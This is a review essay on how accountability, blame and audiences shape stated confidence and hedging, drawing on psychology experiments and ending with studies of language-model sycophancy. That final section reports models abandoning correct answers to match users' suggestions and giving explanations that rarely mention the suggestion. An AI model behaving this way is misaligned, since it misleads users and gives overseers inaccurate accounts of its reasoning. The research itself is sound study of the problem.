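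Without such measures, they expect this kind of blame to encourage defensive bolstering, strategic attitude shifts and deliberate vagueness. It is hard to show that an analyst was wrong if they wrote that an attack "could well" happen. Hindsight makes all this worse, because people who know an outcome tend to exaggerate how predictable it was.

Scoring analysts on accuracy also creates problems. In their chapter, Tetlock and Mellers describe managers at the food company Heinz who earned bonuses only when profits rose from year to year, so they shifted the timing of shipments to produce those increases. Managers of analysts could similarly take on easy questions to raise their scores. The tournament made this harder by giving people who skipped a question their group's median score.

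Tetlock and Mellers give a persuasive account of the cycle, but they do not test it. They call their curves of hits and false alarms speculative, and they do not measure whether agencies' stated probabilities rose after 2001 or fell after Iraq. The tournament can't fill this gap, because its forecasters faced the same penalties for misses as for false alarms.

### Which effects recur across experiments

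*Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, a 2019 review of 266 experiments, finds that accountability has many desirable effects on how individuals make decisions. According to *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes*, the most frequent is that accountable people take longer. This fits the idea that an audience makes people work harder, but they can spend the extra time looking for objections, polishing a defence or reading meaning into irrelevant details.

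In the review's supplement, Aleksovska (2019) explains how the reviewers measured the robustness of each effect. They counted a positive result as 1, a negative one as −1 and no effect as 0, then averaged the results. If two experiments found a positive effect and a third found none, the score would be 0.67. This is a useful summary of a large literature, but it ignores the size of the effects and of the experiments. It also gives a perfect 1 to an effect found in a single experiment, while the effect on decision quality, which the reviewed experiments tested 26 times, could score lower and still be much better established.

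Few studies in this literature examine stated certainty. Of the 211 articles in the review, only three mention confidence or overconfidence in their titles, and five mention both process (or procedure) and outcome accountability in theirs. Other studies, including those by Tetlock and Kim, Siegel-Jacobs and Yates, and Ruscio, measured confidence without mentioning it in their titles, but the evidence that accountability improves calibration still comes from only a few experiments.

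The review stops at 2016, so it leaves out the tournament, the experiments with bugs, and the study in which Pantazi and colleagues failed to reduce the influence of false evidence. The experiment with professional regulators was modeled on Tetlock's murder-trial experiment and is the closest of the later studies to a replication. It confirmed that accountability improves memory and reduces the influence of the order of evidence. The researchers also planned to measure accuracy and integrative reasoning, but their summary of the results lists neither as improved. The regulators did judge the case more accurately than a comparison group of students.

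## Grading one's own essay and choosing for a group

When an audience changes both how well people do and how sure they say they are, it is hard to tell whether the change in confidence was deserved. Researchers can avoid this problem by telling people about the audience only after they finish their work. In *Accountability as a Deterrent to Self-Enhancement*, Sedikides, Herbst and colleagues (2002) asked students at the University of North Carolina to write a one-page essay on whether the United States should explore Mars. After the students finished, the researchers told some of them that they would have to explain, justify and defend the grades they were about to give themselves. Because the groups were random and the essays were already written, the essays should have been about equally good in both groups.

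The accountable students expected a ten-minute conversation with Chris Becker, supposedly a doctoral student who had won awards for writing and teaching. The others learned that nobody could trace their grades to them. Everyone graded five aspects of the essay, such as clarity and logic, and the researchers converted the letter grades to numbers and averaged them. Three more experiments followed the same plan.

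| Experiment | Students | Scale | Average grade, not accountable | Average grade, accountable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77 | 1 to 9 | 6.82 | 6.31 |
| 2 | 82 | 1 to 11 | 9.43 | 7.71 |
| 3 | 150 | 1 to 11 | 8.27 | 7.21 |
| 4 | 115 | 1 to 11 | 7.79 | 7.09 |

On the longer scale, 8 is a B and each point is one step, such as from B to B+. By rough calculations from the reported statistics, the drop was between 0.4 and 0.65 standard deviations in three of the experiments and over 2 in Experiment 2. The p-value in Experiment 1 was borderline. The drop in Experiment 2 is extraordinarily large for a near repeat of Experiment 1, and the researchers don't explain it, so the other three experiments are probably a better guide.

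A student can be certain that she has written a B essay, so a grade is not quite the same as stated confidence. It is also unclear whether the lower grades were more accurate. Sedikides and colleagues describe the drop as a reduction in self-enhancement, the habit of rating oneself too favourably. But they report no independent grades for the essays, so a student who gave herself an A− may have earned it.

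### Being named, being judged and thinking about one's faults

The later experiments tested which part of being accountable lowered the grades. In Experiment 2, all the students expected Becker to see their essay and grades, but only the accountable students expected to defend them. Half the students read that Becker was still in high school and hoped to go to college. Accountability lowered grades whether or not they had read this.

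Students also graded themselves lower when the reader was the expert (8.25 versus 8.93), and this difference did not depend significantly on whether they were accountable. The researchers do not report the anonymous students' averages for each version of Becker, so it is unclear whether those students also marked themselves down for the expert. If they did, they can't have been protecting their reputations. Imagining an expert reader may have made them notice more faults.

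Experiment 3 added students who had to justify their grades in writing without giving their names. Their grades averaged 7.94, closer to the unaccountable students' 8.27 than to the 7.21 of students who expected to defend their grades under their own names. Sedikides and colleagues conclude that accountability lowers grades because it makes people identifiable.

The evidence for this is weaker than the reported result suggests. The researchers report the difference between named and unnamed students as significant at the .04 level, but their averages and F statistic give a p-value of about .08 after the multiple-comparisons correction they say they used. Anonymity also made students feel less accountable: 40 of the 45 named students said they would have to explain their grades, compared with 28 of the 49 unnamed students. The grades still differed between the groups after the researchers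 adjusted for this answer, but a yes-or-no question can't show how seriously students took having to explain themselves.

In Experiment 4, some students read that Becker was very judgmental, would examine every sentence and would record impressions in a notebook. Others read that Becker was relaxed and would avoid forming any impression. Accountable students gave themselves 6.37 when they expected Becker to be judgmental and 7.78 when they expected Becker to be relaxed. The latter score is almost the same as the unaccountable students' average. Having to explain oneself seems to make little difference when the listener won't judge the explanation.

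Sedikides and colleagues think that people who expect a judgment dwell on their weaknesses and therefore grade themselves lower. Students who expected the judgmental Becker reported thinking more about their weaknesses as writers (4.47 against 3.65 on a 7-point scale), and this difference did not depend significantly on whether they were accountable. Yet the unaccountable students in this group gave themselves the highest average grade in the experiment (8.08), so thinking about weaknesses can't be enough to lower a grade. The students also answered these questions after grading themselves, so giving a low grade may have made them think about their weaknesses.

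Students who had their faults in mind but gave themselves high grades when nobody could trace the grades to them may have admitted more to themselves than to the researchers. If so, accountability mainly changed what they reported. But they may instead have noticed their faults and decided that these didn't matter much. Sedikides and colleagues say their measure cannot separate private from public changes. They suggest checking whether the lower grades last a week or a month, which would help because a student who lowered her grade only for Becker's benefit should later raise it again.

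These students heard about the audience after finishing the essay, and this still affected the grades they gave themselves, whereas a warning that came after the evidence did not help Tetlock and Kim's participants. The students could presumably reread their essays, while Tetlock and Kim's participants had to rely on memory. Lowering a grade is also much easier than improving a prediction. Sedikides and colleagues expect a different result if students hear about the conversation only after grading, because the students would then have grades to defend.

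### Responsible for others or accountable to them

Nobody else gained or lost anything from a student's grade. A parent who gives a baby medicine is responsible for what happens to the baby, but does not have to justify the decision to the baby. Responsibility and accountability can each occur without the other, although in ordinary life they often occur together. Losecaat Vermeer, Boksem and Sanfey (2020), in *Third-party decision-making under risk as a function of prior gains and losses*, note that researchers often use the two terms interchangeably.

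Studies of risk-taking suggest that this is a mistake. Pahlke, Strasser and Vieider (2012), in *Risk-taking for others under accountability*, had people make risky decisions that affected both themselves and a passive recipient. Those who also had to justify their choices were less loss averse, meaning that the prospect of losing money deterred them less. Demnitz (2020), in *Risky Choices on Behalf of Others*, asked participants to decide from weather forecasts whether to pay for salting roads, either for themselves or for another participant. Having to justify their decisions made people less cautious when deciding for the other participant. An earlier experiment in the same dissertation, with choices between crops, supported none of its hypotheses, so the evidence is mixed. Still, if accountability were just more responsibility, it should not make people bolder when they are already responsible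 for someone else.

### Counting dots for oneself and for a group

These studies measured risk-taking rather than confidence. *Deciding for others alters metacognition leading to responsibility aversion* (Bao, Edelson and Hare, 2026) measured confidence directly, in a task with no gambles. Volunteers in Zurich met in groups of four strangers, introduced themselves and played two team games. Each then judged alone which of two circles contained more dots. One circle had 50 dots and the other had 52 to 74.

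In each set of ten judgments, a right answer earned money either for the participant alone or for all four members of the group. After each choice, participants rated their confidence from 50% to 100% in steps of 10.

In the main version, 135 people saw the dots for 0.7 seconds. They were about equally accurate when choosing for themselves and for the group, but their confidence was 0.05 standard deviations lower when choosing for the group. In another version, people could look for as long as they liked. The reported results for this version, from 51 people, show a drop of the same size, though its 95% interval just includes zero.

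This effect is very small. On a scale from 50% to 100%, the standard deviation can't be more than about 25 percentage points, so the drop was at most about 1.25 points. Making the dots one standard deviation easier to tell apart changed confidence about eight times as much. The experiment could detect such a small shift because each person made 240 judgments, but nobody listening to the participants would have noticed it.

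The finding that accuracy stayed the same also has a margin of error. For someone who is right 75% of the time, the interval runs from about 1 point less accurate when choosing for the group to nearly 2 points more accurate. The best estimate is a slight improvement, but a decline about as small as the drop in confidence is still just within the interval.

If accuracy did stay the same, the drop in confidence made calibration worse, because these people were already underconfident when choosing only for themselves. Tetlock and Kim's participants, by contrast, were too sure of their predictions about strangers.

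Participants might have been less confident when choosing for the group because they believed they performed worse. To test this, Bao and colleagues gave 108 other people feedback after every judgment and a summary for each condition after every ten. Confidence was 0.10 standard deviations higher than in the version without feedback, and the underconfidence nearly disappeared when people chose for themselves. But they were still 0.06 standard deviations less confident when choosing for the group than for themselves. This gap did not shrink as feedback accumulated, so it is unlikely that people were less confident because they misjudged their own accuracy.

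The amount of money does not seem to explain the drop in confidence either. A right answer for the group paid four times as much in total, so the researchers had another 50 people play only for themselves, for either the normal prize or one four times as large. The larger prize slowed people down but did not significantly change their confidence. In the group experiments, confidence fell more among people who felt closer to their group, with correlations between −.15 and −.30, although the weakest was not significant.

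### How the model separates confidence from evidence

Bao and colleagues analysed the ratings with a model from Guggenmos's *Reverse engineering of metacognition* (2022). In this model, a person forms a noisy impression of which circle has more dots. She chooses the circle it favours, and the strength of the impression determines how confident she feels. She then reports this confidence.

Researchers can estimate the quality of her evidence from her choices. If responsibility made it harder for her to see the difference between the circles, she would make more mistakes at each level of difficulty. The model uses the estimated noise in her impressions to predict how confident she should be, and researchers can compare this prediction with her ratings.

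She can depart from this ideal in two main ways. With more noise in her confidence, her ratings follow the evidence less closely. With a bias, she treats all of her evidence as weaker or stronger than it is. For example, the model can multiply the strength of the evidence by a number φ. With no other bias or noise in her confidence, this gives

stated odds = (warranted odds)^φ.

If her evidence warrants odds of 4 to 1 (80%) and φ is 0.9, she states odds of about 3.5 to 1 (78%). In simulations, Bao and colleagues found that a change in bias, not in noise, accounted for most of the drop in confidence when people chose for the group.

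This makes worse evidence an unlikely explanation, but we still can't tell whether people felt less sure or only said they did. Guggenmos's full model allows for a bias either in how people read their evidence or in the confidence they report. Bao and colleagues list only the first kind among the parameters they used. In their model, someone who felt just as sure when choosing for the group but reported less confidence would therefore be indistinguishable from someone who had discounted her evidence.

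The payment rule gives some reason to trust the ratings. The computer drew a random number between 1 and 100. If it was below the participant's rating, she won 15 francs if her choice was right. Otherwise, she won 15 francs with a percentage chance equal to the number. If her real chance of being right is *s* and she reports *p*, this costs her an average of

15 × (*p* − *s*)² / 2 francs.

She does best by reporting what she believes, as under the Brier score. But understating her confidence by 10 points costs only 7.5 centimes, and understating it by 1.25 points costs about a tenth of a centime. The rule therefore discourages large understatements much more than ones as small as the drop Bao and colleagues found.

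People's choices also seemed to change in a separate task, where they could hand a decision over to experts who were right 70% or 90% of the time. They handed more decisions to the 90% experts when the group's money was at stake, and in simulations the drop in confidence was enough to explain this. But people may also have delegated to avoid a visible mistake, because the experimenters announced each participant's accuracy only for decisions the participant had made.

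Confidence can also change without accuracy when there is no social pressure. Rahnev (2026), in *Confidence-accuracy dissociations in perceptual decision making*, counts well over 50 studies of perception that report this. For example, people who judge which of two overlaid patterns has more contrast are surer when both have high contrast, even if they are no more accurate and have no obvious reputation to protect by sounding surer. A drop in confidence without a drop in accuracy therefore doesn't by itself show pretence, and Bao and colleagues' participants may really have felt less sure.

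Participants in the dot task did not have to justify their choices. But they knew that the experimenter would announce their group earnings in front of the group, and the experimenter also named the person whose results had determined everyone's pay. This comes close to outcome accountability, so the experiment does not isolate responsibility. Bao and colleagues say that people may have expected blame from others or felt guilty without outside pressure. Paying the groups without revealing whose choices had counted would help separate these explanations. The university's summary, *Deciding for others makes us less confident* (Zurich Center for Neuroeconomics), describes the participants as "accountable for others", which does not distinguish responsibility from accountability.

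### Judging somebody whose wrongdoing helped you

Accountability reduced the credit that students gave their own essays, so it might also reduce other self-serving judgments. In *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias*, Lu, Miazek and Bocian (2025) tested whether it reduces people's tendency to judge wrongdoers more kindly when the wrong benefits the person judging.

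In one experiment, 967 people in the United States typed tongue twisters online and learned that they had made nearly twice as many mistakes as another participant. A "decider" then fined them either more than the other person or less, which was unjust but in their favor. Some participants knew from the start that they would have to describe their impressions afterwards, and they later had to explain their judgments in writing. The researchers promised the others anonymity.

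On a 7-point scale of moral character, participants rated the unjust decider 4.33 and the just one 4.13. Accountability did not significantly reduce this difference, and it had no effect on the average rating.

The next experiment used stories about cheating, bribery and software piracy, and told accountable participants they would have to explain themselves in a recorded interview. Its 644 participants rated wrongdoers 3.10 if the wrong served their own interests and 2.73 if it did not, and accountability again made no significant difference. In an experiment with 628 people, asking participants to justify their judgments by norms of justice, instead of just justifying them, also made no significant difference. A final experiment with 641 people tested process and outcome accountability, and neither worked.

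These null results are less decisive than the large samples suggest. In the tongue-twister experiment, the bias was only 0.20 points, so accountability had little to remove. In the interview experiment, the bias was 0.37 points. If that was typical of people without accountability, a rough calculation suggests the experiment had only a slightly better than even chance of detecting an effect that removed the bias completely, and it could easily have missed one that halved it.

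The groups also differed less in accountability than the researchers intended. In the interview experiment, participants rated whether they expected to explain their judgments on a 7-point scale where 4 meant "I am not sure". Accountable participants averaged 5.50 and the control group averaged 4.61, so many in the control group apparently expected to explain themselves too. An online interview with an unknown researcher may also be less daunting than talking to Becker in the next room.

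Lu and colleagues also suggest that people usually don't notice this bias. A student who gives herself an A can foresee that Becker might disagree. But someone who likes a wrongdoer because of a smaller fine may believe she is judging his character, and if she expects an interview, she can prepare other reasons for the same judgment. If so, telling people about the bias should help more than asking them for reasons. It did in Lu and colleagues' first experiment, where a short explanation eliminated the bias, but the same explanation had no significant effect in their last experiment.

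## What a hedge costs and saves the speaker

Whether the students were wise to lower their grades for Becker depends on how listeners treat people who claim too much. In most experiments on this, listeners find a speaker who hedges less persuasive at first than a confident one, but think better of the one who hedged if both turn out to be wrong.

In *Confidence as an expression of commitment*, Vullioud, Clément and colleagues (2017) treat confidence as a commitment. A speaker who commits herself to a message accepts that she will suffer, at least in reputation, if it proves unreliable. They argue that this risk gives listeners a reason to believe her, since anyone could sound sure if doing so carried no risk.

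### Blame for a wrong basketball score

Mahr and Csibra (2021), in *The effect of source claims on statement believability and speaker accountability*, measured both how much people believed a statement and how much they blamed the speaker. In one of their stories, you missed a Boston Celtics game and ask your two brothers how it went. Both say the Los Angeles Lakers won, but they give different scores. Each brother says he saw the game, says somebody told him the result, or just states the result.

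The 427 participants in the first experiment rated from 1 to 6 how much they believed each brother. They then learned that the Celtics had actually won, and rated how much they blamed each brother for misleading them. The table shows the average differences, followed in brackets by each difference divided by its standard deviation.

| Comparison | Belief | Blame |
|---|---|---|
| "I saw" minus "Somebody told me" | 1.75 (0.79) | 1.57 (0.70) |
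| Plain statement minus "Somebody told me" | 1.73 (0.84) | 1.54 (0.69) |
| "I saw" minus plain statement | 0.25 (0.12) | 0.23 (0.14) |

Saying "Somebody told me" made a large difference to both ratings. Saying "I saw" added very little to a plain statement, and only the difference in blame was significant after correction for multiple tests.

Two further experiments suggest this is because people assume that someone who describes an event without naming a source was there. That would give David the credit and blame of an eyewitness without his claiming to be one. In one experiment, 183 participants rated their belief, did 50 sums and then had to recall what each speaker had said about his source. When they misremembered a plain statement, they recalled it as "I saw" 86% of the time on average. In the other experiment, with 159 participants, the figure was 82%.

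A weakness of the question about blame is that someone who never believed Carl was hardly misled by him, so people may blame him less partly because they believe him less. Mahr and Csibra acknowledge that they can't tell whether people believe speakers because the speakers seem accountable, or hold speakers accountable because they believed them. "Somebody told me" also doesn't quite express doubt, since Carl may be certain that his friend got the score right.

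Ordinary hedges may protect speakers less. Collins and Hahn (2019), in *We might be wrong*, ran six experiments with "I suspect" and "I might be wrong, but I think", and found no clear evidence that either phrase protects a speaker's reputation. Speakers who made unlikely claims seemed less reliable whether or not they hedged. Mahr and Csibra suggest that "I suspect" reduces a speaker's commitment less than "Somebody told me" does. The two sets of experiments also measured different things, since a listener could forgive Carl for passing on a wrong score and still not ask him about the next game.

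### Witnesses who were sure and wrong

Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, found in two courtroom experiments that errors hurt witnesses' credibility more when the witnesses had been confident about them. Jarrett (2007) describes both experiments in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*. In the first, 48 students each read one of four versions of a trial transcript. They found a confident witness more credible than an uncertain one, but less credible if the witness had got the time of a thief's departure wrong. In the second, 103 participants initially favored the more confident of two witnesses to a car accident, but switched to the other after learning that both had been wrong about something else that day.

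An uncertain witness who made a mistake was about as likely to produce a guilty verdict as a confident witness who made none. But the first experiment had only about 12 students per version, so it could easily have missed a difference.

Pozzi and Mazzarella (2023), in *Speaker trustworthiness*, used a similar car accident scenario and added a third stage, in which participants learned how good the witnesses' evidence had been. Both witnesses named the same man as a passenger, one confidently and one not. In one experiment (108 participants), the witnesses had named the wrong man, but he had an identical twin who was friends with the driver. In the other (109 participants), the witnesses had named the right man, but camera footage showed that they couldn't have seen his face. Participants rated the witnesses' credibility from 1 to 6 at each stage.

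| What participants knew | Confident witness | Unsure witness |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: testimony only | 4.38 | 3.79 |
| They named the wrong man | 2.67 | 4.10 |
| He had an identical twin | 4.07 | 3.94 |
| Second experiment: testimony only | 4.42 | 4.03 |
| They named the right man | 4.79 | 4.10 |
| They couldn't have seen his face | 3.43 | 3.94 |

Hedging slightly lowered the unsure witness's initial rating but protected him from a large drop later. His rating stayed between 3.79 and 4.10 whatever participants learned, while the confident witness's ranged from 2.67 to 4.79.

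The twin restored most of the confident witness's credibility, so a speaker with good evidence has less to fear from being wrong if she gets a chance to explain. This gives someone under process accountability a reason to state more confidence than someone judged only by the result. She also has a reason not to bluff, because participants rated the confident witness lower for a lucky guess.

Pozzi and Mazzarella's participants saw a confident witness alongside an unsure one and learned directly whether the two were right, which makes overconfidence easy to notice. Distracted listeners may miss overconfidence. *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before* describes an experiment in which one witness was confident both when right and when wrong, while another was confident only when right. Adults normally trusted the second witness later, but adults under mental load trusted the first, as five-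 and six-year-olds did.

### Advisers whom nobody checks

Outside a courtroom, listeners often have to find a speaker's errors themselves. In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) had people estimate strangers' weights from photographs of their heads and shoulders, then revise their estimates after hearing from an adviser. The fictional adviser was either right about five photographs in a row or wrong about all five. Confident advisers said they were 95% sure on average, and unconfident ones said 30%.

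In the first experiment, 184 participants learned the correct weight after each photograph. On a 5-point credibility scale, confident advisers scored higher than unconfident ones when they were right (4.00 against 3.67) and lower when they were wrong (2.23 against 2.84).

The participants were right to treat errors made at 30% and 95% confidence differently. If the errors are independent, an adviser who is honestly 30% sure will be wrong five times in a row about one time in six, compared with about once in three million for one who is honestly 95% sure. But an adviser who is honestly 30% sure will also be right five times in a row only about once in 400, and participants held this against her only slightly. In the second experiment, the difference (4.27 against 4.41) was not significant. Listeners apparently punish overconfidence much more than underconfidence.

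The second experiment, with 377 participants, also varied whether people could find out how accurate the adviser was. Sah and colleagues measured persuasion as how far people moved from their own estimate toward the adviser's, as a share of the distance between the two, so 1 means adopting the advice completely.

| Feedback on the adviser | Confident adviser | Unconfident adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
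| For sale | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |

Confidence made a significant difference only when feedback was unavailable or cost money. Following the more confident adviser is reasonable for someone who knows nothing else about either of them, and MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney argue that people treat confidence as a sign of accuracy until they learn otherwise. But confidence also discouraged people from checking whether the adviser was accurate. Participants who had to pay for feedback bought it for 32% of photographs if their adviser was unconfident, but only 13% if the adviser was confident.

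Even when feedback was free, the confident adviser who was always wrong lost credibility but did not lose significantly more influence than the unconfident one. An adviser who cares only about whether people follow her advice may therefore have less reason to hedge than the credibility ratings suggest.

### The best confidence to state

Suppose an adviser privately believes that a share has a 60% chance of rising this year. She tells a client that she is *r* confident that it will rise. Sounding sure makes her more persuasive, so she gains 12*r* points. If the share doesn't rise and the client checks, she loses 50*r*² points, which makes being caught at 100% four times as costly as being caught at 50%. If *c* is the chance that the client checks, she can expect

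12*r* − *c* × 0.4 × 50*r*² = 12*r* − 20*cr*².

This is highest at *r* = 0.3 / *c*, or at *r* = 100% if *c* is below 0.3. The middle column of the table shows her best answer falling as checking becomes more likely, although her belief stays at 60%.

| Chance of checking | Client punishes only overconfidence | Client punishes both errors |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | 100% |
| 40% | 75% | 90% |
| 50% | 60% | 84% |
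| 60% | 50% | 80% |
| 100% | 30% | 72% |

In the middle column, she is honest only when the chance of checking is 50%. If the client always checks, she does best by saying 30%, which implies that the share probably won't rise, even though she believes it probably will.

The last column adds a penalty of 50(1 − *r*)² points for doubting a share that does rise. Together the penalties work like a Brier score, and her best answer is 0.6 + 0.12 / *c*, up to 100%. More checking then brings her closer to what she believes without pushing her below it. She still exaggerates a little because she gains from being persuasive, but larger penalties would make her exaggerate less. Whether checking makes people honest or timid therefore depends on whether anyone minds when they are too cautious. Sah and colleagues' participants mostly didn't mind, and Pozzi and Mazzarella's unsure witness lost nothing when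 he turned out to be right.

In the example, the client is assumed to be equally likely to check the advice however confident the adviser sounds. If clients check confident advisers less, as Sah and colleagues found, the adviser has another reason to exaggerate her certainty. Raters who rarely check answers could give a language model the same incentive during training.

Some evidence suggests that speakers give up immediate gains to protect their credibility. In *Fool Me Once*, Cooper, Hamman and Weber (2020) studied leaders who knew more than their followers about the returns on a joint investment and often gained more from it. These leaders held back from recommending some investments that could have been profitable for them. However, they were choosing whether to give advice, not how sure to sound.

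### Doubt, blame and politeness

A client who hears "30%" from this adviser learns more about the adviser's fear of being caught than about the share. Hedges can also be unrelated to both. Collins and Hahn say people hedge to soften bad news or to be polite, as well as to avoid a firm commitment.

Suppose a nurse tells a surgeon, "I might be wrong, but I think it's the other knee." She may be unsure, in which case the hedge lets her speak up without overstating her case. She may be nearly certain but want to limit the blame if she is wrong. Or she may be completely certain but not want to embarrass the surgeon in front of the team.

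One way to find out whether a hedge reports real doubt is to ask the speaker privately for a probability and reward her for accuracy. If she says 60%, the doubt was real, whereas 98% means she hedged to avoid blame or to be polite. Shaw, Appio and colleagues (2007) made a similar comparison in *Public Eyewitness Confidence Can Be Influenced by the Presence of Other Witnesses*, collecting half of their witnesses' confidence ratings anonymously and half in front of mock jurors. The public and private ratings differed only when there was more than one witness, so an audience does not always change what people report.

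A researcher could test whether the nurse hedges to avoid blame or to be polite by varying the chance that someone will trace a mistake to her. If she is avoiding blame, she should hedge more when the hospital records who said what. If she is being polite, the records shouldn't matter, but she should stop hedging when the correction embarrasses nobody, for example when the mistake is a misprint on a form. Comparing how she talks to surgeons and to other nurses would be less informative, because she has reason to be polite to a surgeon and a surgeon can also get her into trouble.

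Even if people hedge more on answers that turn out to be wrong, they may still be hedging to protect themselves. The adviser in the example hedges for her own protection, but she hedges less when she is surer. If the client always checks and punishes only overconfidence, she says 30% when she believes 60%, and 60% when she believes 80%. Her hedges would track her accuracy quite well, although both figures are lower than what she believes.

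Even a private answer of 60% would not show that the nurse had doubts before she knew about the audience, because expecting her answer to be recorded may have led her to reread the patient's notes.

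## Language models answering users who show their own view

A user who writes "I think the answer is B, but I'm curious to hear your thoughts" tells a language model what its audience thinks before it answers. People who know their audience's view in advance often shift their stated views towards it, as Tetlock's participants did.

Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani (2024), in *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, tested how such suggestions affect the answers and confidence of five models that are old by current standards. Some questions asked how an unfinished conversation would end, for example whether two people dividing up camping supplies would both be satisfied. Others were factual or logical questions, many of them with ten options. The researchers define accuracy bias as

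accuracy without a suggestion − accuracy with one,

so a positive figure means that suggestions made the model less accurate. The table shows accuracy on the conversation forecasts.

| Model | No suggestion | Suggestion always wrong | Suggestion always right |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 62% | 17% | 93% |
| Mistral 7B | 51% | 11% | 92% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 58% | 19% | 87% |
| Qwen2 72B | 55% | 34% | 73% |

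Wrong suggestions gave LLaMA an accuracy bias of 45 percentage points and Qwen2 one of 21.

Correct suggestions helped, so the overall effect depends on how often the user is right. LLaMA lost 45 points when the user was wrong and gained 31 when the user was right, so the user would have to be right at least 59% of the time to improve its forecasts. On the factual questions, the same calculation gives 45%. A user who is right 45% of the time would be no help on a yes-or-no question but very useful on a question with ten options, where a guess is right only 10% of the time.

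### Better Brier scores from worse answers

Sicilia and colleagues define Brier score bias in the same way, as the Brier score without a suggestion minus the score with one, so a positive bias means that the confidence estimates improved with the suggestion.

They based these estimates either on token probability or on the model's own rating from 1 to 10. To turn such a signal *Z* into *P*, the chance that the answer is right, they used Platt scaling, which fits two numbers, α and β, to a set of answers already marked right or wrong:

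log(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = α*Z* + β.

When every suggestion on the conversation forecasts was wrong, the Brier score based on token probability improved from 0.286 to 0.186, even though accuracy fell sharply. With other mixes of right and wrong suggestions, the scores improved or stayed about the same.

The researchers' explanation is that suggestions made the models' accuracy more predictable. Suppose every LLaMA answer is given a 62% chance of being right without a suggestion and a 17% chance after a wrong one. Both figures are correct on average, but the first earns a Brier score of 0.24 and the second a better score of 0.14, because the model is wrong more consistently after a wrong suggestion. By a rough calculation, using a single probability for all of a model's answers in both conditions would have scored about 0.28 without suggestions and 0.19 with them. These scores are close to what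 the researchers measured, so their estimates did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. An ordinary user also has no set of marked answers to use in rescaling the confidence a model states.

Their correction, SyRoUP, adds the user's behaviour to the formula. It distinguishes between users who suggest nothing, users who suggest an answer without saying how sure they are, and users who suggest one with low or high confidence. In effect, each kind of behaviour gets its own α and β, so the same token probability might mean a 60% chance that the model is right when the user has suggested nothing and a 30% chance after a hesitant suggestion.

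When simulated users' stated confidence matched how often they were right, ordinary Platt scaling of token probabilities did 0.6% worse on the conversation forecasts than always stating the average accuracy, while the corrected version did 5% better. When users' confidence didn't match how often they were right, the corrected version did only 0.2% better than stating the average accuracy.

The models' written explanations gave little warning either. Half of the Qwen2 explanations shown to graduate students followed a wrong suggestion, but only 1.5% of the explanations mentioned one.

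### How sure the user sounds

In some versions, the simulated user added "I am about 20% sure I am correct" or the same sentence with 80%. The percentage made little difference. When the suggestions on the conversation forecasts were wrong, Qwen2 was right 38% of the time if the user said she was 20% sure and 35% if she said 80%. No other model's accuracy differed by more than three points between the two versions on either kind of question.

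A user who is 20% sure that the answer is yes thinks it is probably no, so someone who took her figure at face value would move towards no. The models still moved towards yes, and wrong suggestions made at 20% confidence cut their accuracy on the forecasts by 17 to 48 points. The models seem to have responded to the answer she named and largely ignored her stated confidence.

Newer models respond more to certainty expressed in words. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) took 500 questions from each of three collections and added remarks ranging from "I think maybe" to "I'm certain". None of the questions had an agreed right answer, and one collection asked who was at fault in a personal conflict. They paired each remark with an opposite one and compared how often a model gave an answer when the user favoured it and when the user opposed it. Their score is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio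 of these two frequencies, so 0.3 means the model gave the answer about twice as often when the user favoured it.

On the personal conflicts, the average score ranged from 0.13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (1.3 times as often) to 0.52 for Mistral Large 3 (3.3 times as often). Scores generally rose with the user's certainty. On debate questions, however, Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed less with users who sounded certain, so its answers still depended on the user's certainty.

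Telling the models not to be sycophantic reduced the effect in some and increased it in others. Having them consider what they would answer if the user had assumed the opposite worked better. On debate questions with a user who sounded certain, this cut Claude Opus 4.6's score from 1.40 to 0.02, though it made Haiku even more contrary.

When a model changes its answer only because the user sounds certain, Bhalla and Gligorić regard the change as a response to social pressure, since the user has offered no new facts or arguments. That seems too strict. If people who sound certain are right more often than people who sound hesitant, their certainty is evidence, though weaker evidence on a question with no agreed answer.

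### Switching when the model was already unsure

A model may also adopt a user's view because it had no stable answer to begin with. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tried to separate this from a general tendency to agree. They tested GPT-5.4 and six open models with 24 to 70 billion parameters on ten-option questions about medical diagnosis, medical treatment, economics and business.

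They first put each question to a model 100 times, or 50 times for GPT-5.4, and measured how much its answers varied. Their measure is entropy,

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

where *p* is the share of runs in which the model chose an option and the sum covers all the options. Entropy is 0 if the model always gives the same answer, about 0.47 if it splits 90 to 10 between two answers, and 1 if it splits evenly between two.

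They then cut the question to four options and let the model choose one. Next, they offered it a fifth option, which was always wrong, and asked it to choose between that option and its first answer. The table shows how often the models switched, averaged over all seven.

| Questions | Same answer every time (*H* = 0) | Answers varied (*H* > 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 29% | 40% |
| Treatment | 25% | 35% |
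| Economics | 10% | 38% |
| Business | 16% | 30% |

Llama 3.3 70B showed the largest difference on economics, where it switched answers on 7% of the questions it had always answered the same way and 77% of the others. The corresponding rates for GPT-5.4 were 6% and 22% on economics, but 17% and 18% on diagnosis.

Guo and colleagues call switching at *H* = 0 pure sycophancy, and argue that studies that ignore uncertainty overestimate sycophancy. Judging by their figures, the overestimate is usually small. On diagnosis, the models switched on 31% of all questions and on 29% of those with *H* = 0.

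Sycophancy also probably doesn't account for all of the 29%. In the main experiment, the wording was simply "Consider this alternative option", so the user expressed no opinion that the model could agree with. Being asked to reconsider could still suggest that the first answer was wrong, much as Tetlock and Boettger's students may have assumed that an experimenter had a reason for mentioning tennis.

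The change from ten options to four creates another problem. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer all 100 times. The researchers kept three of the nine wrong options and drew the new suggestion from the other six. That wrong answer therefore has a one in nine chance of being the new suggestion, in which case the model "yields" by returning to it. It has a five in nine chance of not being offered at all, in which case the model starts from a second choice that it may be quite unsure of. Both cases count as switching under certainty. This should matter most in subjects where a model is often wrong, and may explain part of the gap between medicine and economics.

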